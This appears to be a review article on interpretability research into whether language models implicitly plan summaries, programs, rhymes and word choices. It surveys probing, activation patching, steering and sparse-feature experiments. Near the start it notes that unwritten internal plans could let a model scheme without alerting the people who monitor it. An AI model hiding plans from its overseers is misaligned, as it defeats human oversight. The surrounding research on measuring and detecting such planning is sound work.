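# Do language models plan the structure of a response before writing it? Evidence from summaries and programs

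## What would it mean for a language model to plan a response before writing it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Researchers have raised the possibility of implicit planning, in which the network settles part of a response internally some time before writing it. That early choice may then shape the text leading up to that part. This question belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks compute.

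Language models may seem to plan because their output has an overall structure. A summary of a court ruling tends to give the outcome before the reasons, and a computer program creates variables near the top that it will use near the bottom. When a person writes this way, readers assume that the person thought ahead. That inference is much less safe for a model, partly because researchers have defined "plan" in ways that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. The question also matters in practice because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, unwritten plans could let a model scheme without alerting the people who monitor it.

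### How a transformer generates text

Researchers call the pieces of text tokens: short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks, line breaks. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the network runs again on a text that is one token longer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

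$$p(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

Here $w_k$ is the $k$-th of the text's $n$ tokens, and $w_{<k}$ is all the tokens before it. The formula does not specify how the network computes each factor. If there is a plan, it has to be somewhere in that computation.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one stream of numbers for each token position and carries all the streams through a stack of layers. Each stream starts as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some scaling steps, the update is

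$$x_i^{l}=x_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}$$

where $x_i^{l}$ is the hidden state, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $f$ comes from a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in material from earlier positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Later layers pick up what earlier layers added, and information stays in the stream unless some layer removes it.

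Attention connects the positions. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel. A head gives a weight to every position up to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold to the current position's stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory. No position can draw on a later one, so only the last position has access to the whole text so far, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. The network computes the next token from the final hidden state at that position.

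This architecture could store a plan in the hidden states at earlier positions, which remain available as the model writes. For example, a hidden state at the end of the prompt could contain the topic of the answer's third paragraph, and an attention head could retrieve it four hundred tokens later. However, each layer's attention takes its input from the layer below, so the lower layers at one position cannot access anything the network worked out only near the top of the stack at the previous position.

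But a language model can also write a response without a plan. When it summarizes a document, the prompt remains available throughout, so at every token the network can compute afresh what a good summary, begun in this way, would contain next. A model that improvises like this chooses each token when it gets there, with no earlier internal commitment. Since the document never changes, a few hundred fresh decisions about it can be as consistent as one decision made early and kept. The output alone therefore can't show whether the model planned or improvised. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent might have compared two routes, followed a cached habit or applied a local rule, and an observer who sees only the turn cannot tell which.

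### Explicit and implicit plans

A language model can write out an explicit plan before it answers. For example, a model asked to summarise a report on a closed bridge may first write an outline (cause, cost, reopening date) and then the summary. A chain of thought, the working-out that many models write before an answer, is also an explicit plan. Anyone can compare the outline with the result, but a written plan can also be made up to fit an answer the model reached in some other way.

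Now suppose that the model writes no outline and opens with "The bridge will stay shut for three reasons." The word "three" commits the summary to giving three reasons. The hidden states may already have contained those reasons when the model wrote "three". Alternatively, "three" may just have been a likely next word, and the model then wrote later sentences to match it. The model had an implicit plan only in the first case. An implicit plan is a representation of later output that exists only in the hidden states and shapes the text leading up to that output.

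Code raises the same doubt in a more compact form. Consider a short Python function that computes an average:

```python
def mean(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

In a function called `mean`, the line `total = 0` is useful only because of the lines below it. A model might write it because it already represents the loop or the final division. But many functions called `mean` begin this way, and a model that had learned only that pattern would write the same line. What looks like planning by the model may therefore be a pattern learned from code that human programmers planned.

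In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They call planning explicit when the planning representations are part of the model's output, and implicit when they are part of its hidden activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, including its hidden states. Researchers disagree about what a hidden activation has to do to count as planning.

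### The weak definition and the strict one

The most permissive definition is the Planning Decodability Hypothesis, which Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) state in *Parascopes*. Under this definition, a model plans at a given scale, such as that of a paragraph, if information about content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before it generates that content. They deliberately set a low threshold, counting any method as a decoder if it reconstructs future content better than chance. Their definition replaces an argument about an anthropomorphic word with a measurement, takes no position on mechanism, and applies to an outline as easily as to a single word. The last advantage matters because stricter definitions are awkward to apply to anything much longer than a phrase.

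Ma and Rui (2026) define their terms more carefully in *Where's the Plan?*, which studies rhyming couplets. Couplets are a common test case because the first line fixes the sound on which the second must end. If the later rhyming word is substantially easier to decode at one position than at others, they say only that the position holds a "planning-compatible" representation. They call a position a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its hidden state with one from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

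Hanna and Ameisen go further and define planning causally. In their sense, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a token or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to output that token or concept later than the next token, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to choose the words in between so that the token or concept fits, which is backward planning. For example, in the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant," both conditions hold over a distance of two words if an early representation of "accountant" leads the model to write "an" rather than "a".

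Maar and colleagues also use the terms forward planning and backward planning, but define them differently. For them, forward planning means creating representations that encode properties of a later goal word, and backward planning means using those representations to generate the words before it. Only their definition of *successful* planning requires the representations to cause the goal word to appear, and it also requires the intermediate words to make the goal word more likely. What Hanna and Ameisen call forward planning is therefore closer to what Maar and colleagues call successful forward planning.

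In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn the strict idea into a procedure. They find an internal feature that promotes a particular future token, suppress it at an early position, and let the model continue. They call it planning if the next token changes, at least one other token in between changes, and the future token disappears from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the token it promotes, they call it improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if the future token already appears in the prompt or if the suppression reduces the output to nonsense.

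The procedure is usefully concrete, but it does not quite capture backward planning. Suppressing a feature might change the course of the text for some unrelated reason, and the future token would then disappear as a side effect. The words in between would also change, even though they had never been chosen to lead up to that token. The requirement about the next token could also exclude real plans, because a plan might leave the next word unchanged and alter only the fifth.

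Sion's framework separates future-directed content, the computation that constructs or updates that content, and the causal guidance of what the system does. It does not count evidence for one as evidence for the others. The weak definition of planning is about content, while the strict one is about guidance. Neither requires the network to have compared several possible responses and picked one, though that is much of what people mean when they say someone planned a speech.

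### Counting by twos, and the capital of Texas

Hanna and Ameisen test the weak definition on a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, could probably predict many of the later numbers from the hidden state at "6". It could learn, for example, that the number seven places later is always fourteen higher. Under the weak definition, the model would then already be planning to write 20. But the model can produce 20 by adding two to 18, without using anything it computed at 6, so the representation of 20 may exist only in the probe.

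Better controls would not rescue the weak definition. Pochinkov and colleagues concede that a sufficiently complex probe might infer plans that are not there. The obvious control is a predictor that sees only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden state has contributed nothing. This comparison is sound practice, but the input determines a deterministic model's hidden states, so, as Sion observes, they can hold no information that the input lacks. A probe can show that the network has put some of that information into an accessible form, but not whether the network uses it.

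Their other example is "The capital of Texas is Austin." The model might form a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and if deleting it stopped the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the forward condition would be met. The backward condition requires that the representation also caused the model to write "is". It probably didn't, because the grammar calls for "is" even if the model doesn't know the capital.

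The example also shows why the intermediate words can't be judged by likelihood alone. "The capital of Texas is" makes "Austin" extremely likely, regardless of what the hidden states contained when the model wrote "is". Words that lead up to a goal are evidence of backward planning only if the model's representation of the goal caused it to write them.

Wu and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*. Under their *pre-caching* hypothesis, a model computes things at one position that are irrelevant to the token it must predict there but may be useful for later ones. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that best serve the current token are already the ones that would help most with later tokens, and later tokens can be predicted from the hidden state for that reason alone. For example, a hidden state that encodes "this is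 a recipe" helps predict both the present word and most of the words to come. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) accordingly treats pre-caching as separate from look-ahead, the ability to predict future tokens from a hidden state.

Pre-caching differs from planning under the strict definition, although the two sound alike. If a model stored "Austin" at "Texas", where it did not help predict "is", that would clearly be pre-caching, but it would fail the backward condition. In the accountant sentence, the representation of the later word helps determine the very next token, so it is not pre-caching, but Hanna and Ameisen want to count such cases as planning.

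The strict definition is hard to apply to summaries and programs for a different reason. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that it is hard to quantify whether a context licenses one specific word or many, and this is even harder with a paragraph, because almost any opening licenses almost any sensible continuation. Suppose that a model settles on putting the cost last before it starts the bridge summary. The sentences about the cause need not contain any word that prepares for the cost, so the only sign of the plan might be that the early sentences don't mention the cost. It seems wrong not to call this a plan, since outlining is mostly deciding what goes where. A reasonable extension of the strict test would be to change the early representation and see whether the order of the points changes, including which points come later.

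### Four tools and what their results can show

To train a **probe**, a researcher records hidden states from many runs, labels each with some property of the text that followed, and fits a small classifier or regression to predict the label from the hidden state. High accuracy on held-out runs shows that the property can be decoded at that position and layer. This is a correlation, and Ferrando and colleagues stress that it gives no evidence that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned part of the task itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on randomised labels. Ma and Rui warn that a position that attends strongly to an informative word will contain traces of that word even if no later computation uses them. If a probe fails, the information may still be present at another position, or in a form that the probe could not extract with the data it had.

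In **activation patching**, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the model continue generating. With two versions of the bridge report, one blaming corrosion and the other a collision, the researcher would check whether the patched run starts to summarise the other version. If it does, the later text depends on something in that hidden state. This is causal evidence, but it is coarse, because the patch copies everything in the vector at once. The patch may also change only the first word of the answer, and the rest may then follow from that word, which could be mistaken for a plan. A null result is weak evidence too, because in this example the original report is still in the prompt and the model can draw on it at later positions. Ferrando and colleagues also describe self-repair, in which later parts of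 a network compensate for an intervention, and warn that replacing a hidden state with zeros or noise can put the network into conditions that never arise in normal use.

**Steering.** The researcher adds a direction to a hidden state, rather than replacing the state, while the model generates: $h' = h + \lambda v$, in the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026), where $\lambda$ sets the strength. One common way to find $v$ is to subtract the average hidden state over one set of prompts from the average over another. Maar and colleagues take successful steering as evidence of forward planning. They argue that changing an early position would not predictably alter a later word if that position held no representation of the word. This argument has some force when $v$ comes from differences that occur naturally at that position. Still, strong steering can add information that the model would not have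 represented there on its own, and success then shows only that later positions *can* use such information. Jacopin notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) that steering right next to the target word may only bias the output directly, which is compatible with improvisation. If steering fails, the direction, layer or strength may have been wrong, so Jacopin describes claims that his tests do not support as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

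**Sparse features.** The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything by themselves, in part because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$, and reconstructs the original from it. Training keeps almost all the entries of $z$ at zero for any given input, and ideally each entry, called a feature, comes to stand for one concept. A transcoder does something similar for a feed-forward block, predicting the block's output from its input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes, so the label is their interpretation. If a feature labelled "accountant" is active before the word appears, it is a readable candidate for a plan, and researchers can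 test it by setting the feature to zero and seeing which words change. If they find no such feature, the model may still have a plan, because the auxiliary network may have failed to learn the feature or the search may have missed it.

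## Can the shape of a whole response be read from the model before the first word?

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, then computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. If the form of the answer is already determined by then, that hidden state is an obvious place to look for evidence of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on this hidden state and concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt. Later experiments suggest that much of what the probes detect is information about the prompt.

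### Six properties of a response

Dong and colleagues take a prompt $x$ and the model's greedy response $y$, which is the one it writes by choosing the most likely token at every step. A rule $g$ turns the response into a label, such as its number of tokens. The probe $q$ has to predict that label from the prompt's hidden state at some layer $l$:

$$q(H_x^{l})\approx g(y)$$

If the predictions are clearly better than chance, they conclude that the model plans its response. This applies the weak definition of planning to a whole response. They chose properties that the first token of the response cannot determine, and wrote prompts to elicit each one.

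| Property of the response | What the model has to do | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an everyday instruction | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Choice of character | Continue a story with one sentence that introduces a new animal | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
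| Correctness of the answer | Analyse a hard exam question, then choose | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Agreement between stance and fact | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | CREAK, FEVER |

The researchers filtered the responses heavily. In the story task, they kept only responses that used one of the model's four most common animals, and threw out any that named several animals or named one in the first two words. They also balanced the number of responses per animal, so a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time.

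Each probe was a small network with one hidden layer. Dong and colleagues trained it on 60% of the examples, validated it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They searched for the best language-model layer to probe and the best width for the probe's hidden layer, from 1 to 1,024 units. They used the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The base versions have had no training in following instructions.

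In the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. The correlations were weaker in the base models but still positive, and the other four probes beat chance in both kinds of model. The probes also worked, less accurately, on data from a different source. For example, a probe trained on the grade-school problems of GSM8K could still rank the competition problems of MATH by how many steps the model would take. The probes therefore hadn't just memorised the quirks of one dataset, but they may have relied on cues common to both, since hard maths problems probably have similar features across datasets.

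Small probes were enough, since performance levelled off before 128 hidden units on every task. Length and step count were easiest to decode in the middle layers, while the animal and the multiple-choice answer were clearest in late layers. Correctness and stance were about equally easy to decode in all but the first few layers. Dong and colleagues argue that these signals must come from learned computation and not from "simple statistical correlations", because they build up through the layers. But a network also needs several layers to recognise a hard question, so the build-up is equally consistent with a representation of the prompt that improves from layer to layer.

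They tested length and animal choice on ten chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models. Here too, the reason may be that larger models plan more, or only that they represent the prompt in more detail.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes while the model was writing. In the story task and on medical exam questions, the probes did well at the start of the response, got worse in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model first represents an overall goal, then mostly local wording, and then the goal more clearly again as context accumulates. But a plan is hardly needed to explain the recovery, because the text written so far increasingly reveals the answer.

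The dip in the middle may instead come from how the probes were trained. To get more data, Dong and colleagues cut responses off several tokens before the revealing word and added the hidden states from those points to the dataset. The probes therefore had training examples from the end of the prompt and from shortly before the animal's name, but perhaps few from in between. They would then do badly there even if the hidden states still contained the information.

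This augmentation also makes the main result harder to interpret. The truncated examples went into the same split as their originals, so the test set apparently contained both. If so, the main scores mix predictions made before the first word with predictions made shortly before the animal appears.

### Moving an animal from one story to another

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story task using only the last token of the prompt. They took 1,000 opening sentences from TinyStories, asked each model to continue with one sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the continuations that contained one of that model's four most common animals, usually 600 or more. On Llama-3-8B, which was also in the original study, their probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) The scores came close to 0.6 on the Qwen3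 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and stayed below 0.5 on the rest.

The animal can therefore be decoded before the first word, at least in some models. Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the hidden state the probe used also determined the animal. Suppose one opening sentence led to a fox and another to an owl. They copied the hidden states at the last token of the owl prompt, at every layer, into the run on the fox prompt. This forces the model to begin with the first word of the owl continuation, and any later token that attends to the patched position receives the owl prompt's information. If the choice of animal were stored at that position, the story should now contain an owl.

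In every patched model, the animal changed in under 30% of cases, and it changed to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10%. If the patch merely disturbed the model, and it then chose at random among the other three common animals, about a third of the changes would match the other prompt by chance, which is roughly the ratio of these two figures. Both are upper limits across several models, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that even the matches may owe little to a transferred plan.

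Hanna and Ameisen note that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen3 models. They also concede that several features may jointly determine the animal, in which case an experimenter would have to find and change all of them. They patched every layer, so a plan spread over the layers at the last token would not explain a failed patch. The plan would have to be spread over several positions, which is quite possible in a transformer. The opening sentence and the instruction keep their original hidden states, and the model can attend to them when it reaches the animal. It may have chosen the fox at the full stop of the opening sentence, with the last token holding only a copy of that choice.

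That reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the original argument. The replication's probes worked on the last token. If they decoded an unused copy there, their success was not evidence that anything at that position guides the story. The reply also becomes harder to test as it is extended to more positions. An experimenter who patches enough positions has swapped the entire prompt, which will change the animal whether or not the model had a plan.

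To be useful, the reply would need to specify a limited set of positions, such as the instruction and formatting tokens that follow the opening sentence. If patching only those positions made the owl appear in the other story, the case that the model chose the owl early would be much stronger. It would still not be conclusive, because the patched states might contain only a general impression of the story, such as a wood at night, from which the model picks an owl later.

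Hanna and Ameisen have a further reason for doubt, which is that the words before the animal are generic. "A small, curious fox", for example, begins with a description that fits many animals. Nothing in the sentence prepares for "fox" the way "an" prepares for "accountant" in their agreement experiments. This is evidence against planning as they define it, but weaker evidence against an early choice, because a model could choose a fox well in advance without needing to prepare for it.

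### What the prompt gives away

If the hidden state doesn't determine the animal, the probe most likely predicts it because the prompt contains clues. A story that opens beside a pond will often include a frog or a duck, as any reader could guess from the opening. Greedy decoding makes this problem worse. Without random sampling, the prompt fixes the entire response whether or not the model plans it, so any good representation of the prompt will predict the response to some extent. Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with chance, but a predictor given only the text would be a more informative baseline. Neither they nor Hanna and Ameisen report one for the animals.

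Such comparisons exist for response length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states at the last prompt token. On GSM8K problems answered by Llama-3.1-8B, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression using only the prompt's length and word frequencies reduced the error to 50.5 tokens, and the probe reduced it to 42.3. Crude surface features therefore account for half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median, and a better text-only predictor might account for more.

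Their predictions at the end of the prompt were most accurate when the prompt asked Llama to count down from a given number to zero. The probe's error was 5.3 tokens, against 150 for the constant guess, yet counting down needs no more planning than counting up by twos. In 22 attempts, probes trained on the counting tasks never beat the constant guess on a natural-language dataset, which suggests that they had learned something specific to counting.

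Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, needed to predict response lengths so that they could schedule requests on busy servers. They compared a probe on the hidden states with predictors built on BERT and OPT, two separate language models that see only the prompt's text. They also asked each model to estimate the length of its own answer. The table gives average errors in tokens on Alpaca, a collection of single instructions.

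| Model that writes the answer | Average length of answer | Probe on hidden states | BERT, text only | OPT, text only | Model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 237.6 | 56.9 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 132.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250.3 | 46.8 | 102.9 | 112.8 | 285.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 725.9 | 189.0 | 200.0 | 201.8 | 656.2 |

The hidden states helped in every case, but by very different amounts. The probe's error was less than half of BERT's for Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 5% lower than BERT's for the Qwen model. Part of the large gap for Llama may only mean that a larger model understands the prompt better, since BERT is much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A fairer control would use the hidden states of another large model that reads the same prompt but does not write the answer.

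Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this control for correctness. They trained probes to predict whether, for example, Llama would answer a question correctly, using either Llama's own hidden states or those of Gemma or Qwen. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no advantage over the other models' states in mathematics, and for two of the three models they gave none on factual questions. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a probe could do well by learning which questions are hard for all the models. On only the questions where the models' results differed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but still none for mathematics.

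Other work on correctness points the same way, though results vary a lot between tasks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports only a small gain from hidden states. Hidden states alone gave an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for a baseline of token probabilities and features of the question, and adding them to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05. (AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.) In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier that saw only the question reached 0.74 on a set of reasoning tasks but 0.53 on medical questions, so a text-only control from one task can't replace a control on another.

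Counting correctness as part of a plan is also conceptually doubtful. As *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out, correctness is a relation between the output and the world, and the model need not represent it. The hidden states in that study improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise. A model that is about to give a wrong answer has presumably not planned to be wrong. The factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found may reflect whether the model has stored the fact, which is little evidence about the shape of the response. Two of the six properties in the original study, correctness and the match between stance and fact, are therefore weak evidence of planning, however well a probe predicts them.

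Length is a better candidate for a property that can be read before the first word. Merzouk and colleagues predicted it with a probe and also estimated how accurate such a prediction could be. They sampled ten responses to each GSM8K prompt and found that a typical response differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens. A predictor that has only the prompt cannot do much better than that. Their probe closed 69% of the gap between the error from guessing the same length for every prompt and this limit.

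Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding or subtracting the probe's direction at one layer, which changed the typical response length smoothly from 0.65 to 1.21 times normal. The direction can evidently control length, but they did not compare it with random directions. Because they steered at every token, they might only have made the model more or less likely to stop at each moment, without changing any estimate formed in advance. They avoid the word "plan" because their experiments do not show that the model uses the estimate when it is not being steered.

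If the model makes an early estimate of the response's length, it does not seem to stick to it. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, a probe applied at every token clearly beat a countdown from the prediction at the end of the prompt, so the hidden states gain information about length as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, and barely changed at comparable points elsewhere. This looks like a revision after the model discovers a mistake, though the probe may simply have learned to associate the word "Wait" with long responses.

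### The model's own estimate of its length

Dong and colleagues tested whether models can report their plans when asked, which would be easier than training a probe. They asked chat models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it, and prompted base models for the same estimate using worked examples that included the lengths. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths. Most chat models did slightly better, but were still far less accurate than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states encode more planning information than the models can explicitly access.

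Wen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B misjudged the length of its own answers on Alpaca by 285 tokens on average. Those answers averaged 250 tokens, so predicting zero every time would have been more accurate. Estimates from Qwen3-30B-A3B were only slightly more accurate than predicting zero, but this model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and its estimates may have left that reasoning out.

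A poor sense of how long a token is could explain some of these errors. It does not explain the result of Dong and colleagues, who measured only whether the estimates ranked the responses correctly by length. The comparison is still uneven because, for Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, Wen and colleagues had about 41,000 training examples pairing prompts with the model's real answer lengths, while the model had to estimate without such training. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, and Dong and colleagues compared the estimates with responses from a separate run without that request.

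Most likely, the hidden states contain information related to length, but ordinary training never taught the model to turn it into a number. This is equally compatible with the model having a plan it cannot output and with it having no plan. A model that only detects that an algebra problem is hard would have the same kind of information and the same difficulty expressing it as a token count.

### Why a hidden state contains information about later tokens

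The prompt's wording explains why a predictor outside the model can guess the response, but not why a network that has to predict only one token at a time would keep information about that response in an accessible form. In 2024, *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* tested whether the model computes some features only for later use (pre-caching) or whether features for the current token happen to help later (breadcrumbs).

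The test depends on how training works. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its total prediction error, or loss, over all positions in a text. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j>i$ train the computation at one position to help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier hidden states and use the information in them, but it is never trained to store information there for later use. The myopia gap is how much worse this model performs than an ordinary one, and it measures how much pre-caching improves performance.

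The first experiment used a task designed to require pre-caching. A two-layer transformer received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to output the sum of the sines of the previous ten. It has too few layers to compute ten sines and add them in one step, so it does much better if it computes each sine when the number arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the current output. When 30% of positions required a sum, the ordinary model had a normalised error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to pre-cache even when only 1% of positions required a sum.

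The result was very different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short texts. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic version 3.40. A version that could not use earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic version kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model to predict only the next token while using the ordinary GPT-2's hidden states for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, which means that the ordinary version gave up almost no performance on the next token to help predict later ones.

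For GPT-2, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions can use. The gap grew with size in a second set of models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger ones. Even those are small by current standards. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, too short to contain a response with much structure, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit from planning one.

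Breadcrumbs are a simple explanation for the probing results. A hidden state that represents "difficult algebra problem" helps the model choose a suitable opening, and it also predicts a long solution with many steps. A probe can therefore decode the length from that state even if the model has not planned it.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* later added an explanation that Wu and colleagues had not separated out, which it calls circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training builds a circuit to compute a feature that is useful at some positions, the circuit will also run at positions where the result isn't useful. In a model trained on the board game Othello, circuit sharing contributed more than pre-caching did to the representation of squares that had no bearing on the next move. In the story task,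 a model needs to work out which animals suit the story when it reaches the animal, and the same circuit might also run at the end of the prompt simply because the weights are the same.

Ordinary training may still produce longer foresight. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's processing of the prompt reveals about tokens at increasing distances into its output. The information was mostly about the next few tokens when the model generated strings from a formal grammar, but it extended much further when the model had to find a path through a graph, where an early wrong turn can make the rest of the path wrong. The myopia gap on short natural texts may therefore be a poor guide to tasks in which early choices constrain later ones.

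*LightMTP* (2026) studied models trained to predict several future tokens at once. Probes could decode more of the upcoming text from these models' final layer, but beyond a certain point the models became worse at predicting the next token. At that scale, information about later text competes with the information needed to predict the next token. Training a model only on next-token prediction should therefore favor features that help with both.

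## Does the information about later words cause the words in between?

Rhyme and grammatical agreement suit causal tests because an experimenter can predict what a plan would change. A line that has to end in "rabbit" needs different earlier words than one that has to end in "habit", and "accountant" needs "an" before it. If a model plans backward, changing its early representation of the later word should predictably change the words before it.

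### "Rabbit" at the line break

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out what led Haiku to write "rabbit", the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can contribute to the output of all later feed-forward blocks. Some of the features that mattered most for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

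When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the words before it changed as well. Maar and colleagues reproduce one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison "like a starving" is gone because it fits an animal but not a habit. The early features therefore influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, as the strict definition of planning requires.

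The researchers also injected words unrelated to the poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made Haiku end its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem about moonlight then ended with a meadow's "verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light" but fits the words before it. When they tried the same kind of intervention at each position in the carrot couplet, it changed the last word only at the line break.

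The evidence from Haiku is striking but narrow. By Jacopin's account, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed the others, or Haiku may not always have planned. They also gave no figure for the strength of the steering. Maar and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment, because the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Open models may behave differently. When Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on the same couplet, it improvised the ending.

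### "An" before "accountant"

A plan for only one word ahead is easier to test thoroughly. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded whether Qwen3 models of five sizes continued with "a" or "an". The descriptions do not name the profession or object, so a model can choose the article reliably only if it has already worked out the noun.

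Most of the nouns needed "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would usually be right. The recall of "an" is more informative. It is the share of the 105 nouns needing "an" for which the model wrote it. This recall was zero for the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, rose through the 4B and 8B models, and exceeded 80% only for the 14B model. All five models wrote "a" for more than 80% of the nouns that needed it.

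In a second task, the smaller models could work out a number when they had to write it, but often did not use it to choose the verb one word earlier. The task was to complete a text such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where the right verb is "is" because one cat remains. The smaller models often chose "are" and then gave the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". Models with 8B or more parameters always chose "is" when it was correct.

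Hanna and Ameisen then looked at the last token of the prompt for features that represented the noun. A feature counted if it promoted the noun directly, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had wrongly written "a", multiplying them by five raised the probability of "an" substantially. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which a model can produce by default. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen active features occasionally did harm, and boosting random features did not help.

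The "accountant" feature influences the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features, such as one that promotes "an". A simpler possibility was that it pushes the output directly towards both "an" and "accountant", because the vectors for the two words are similar. A separate mechanism could then promote both articles whenever a noun is due, leaving the direct push to favour "an". To test this, the researchers changed the noun features again but froze all the others, leaving only the direct path to the output. The effects shrank, and boosting the noun features now did harm as often as it helped. This control makes the experiment convincing evidence of backward planning.

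This is still planning only one word ahead. One could also object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, so it doesn't need to choose "an" to prepare for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that the model also gets "is 1" right in the cat sentences, where a verb and a number are much less likely to form a unit. That is a fair reply, but the cat sentences also show planning only one word ahead.

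The link from noun to article also seems to work only where an article is already due. When the researchers boosted the same noun features in the middle of children's stories, the noun often appeared but seldom had "a" or "an" in front of it. They take this as more evidence that the noun features do not promote articles directly. It also means the features don't trigger a general procedure for producing the words that should come before the noun.

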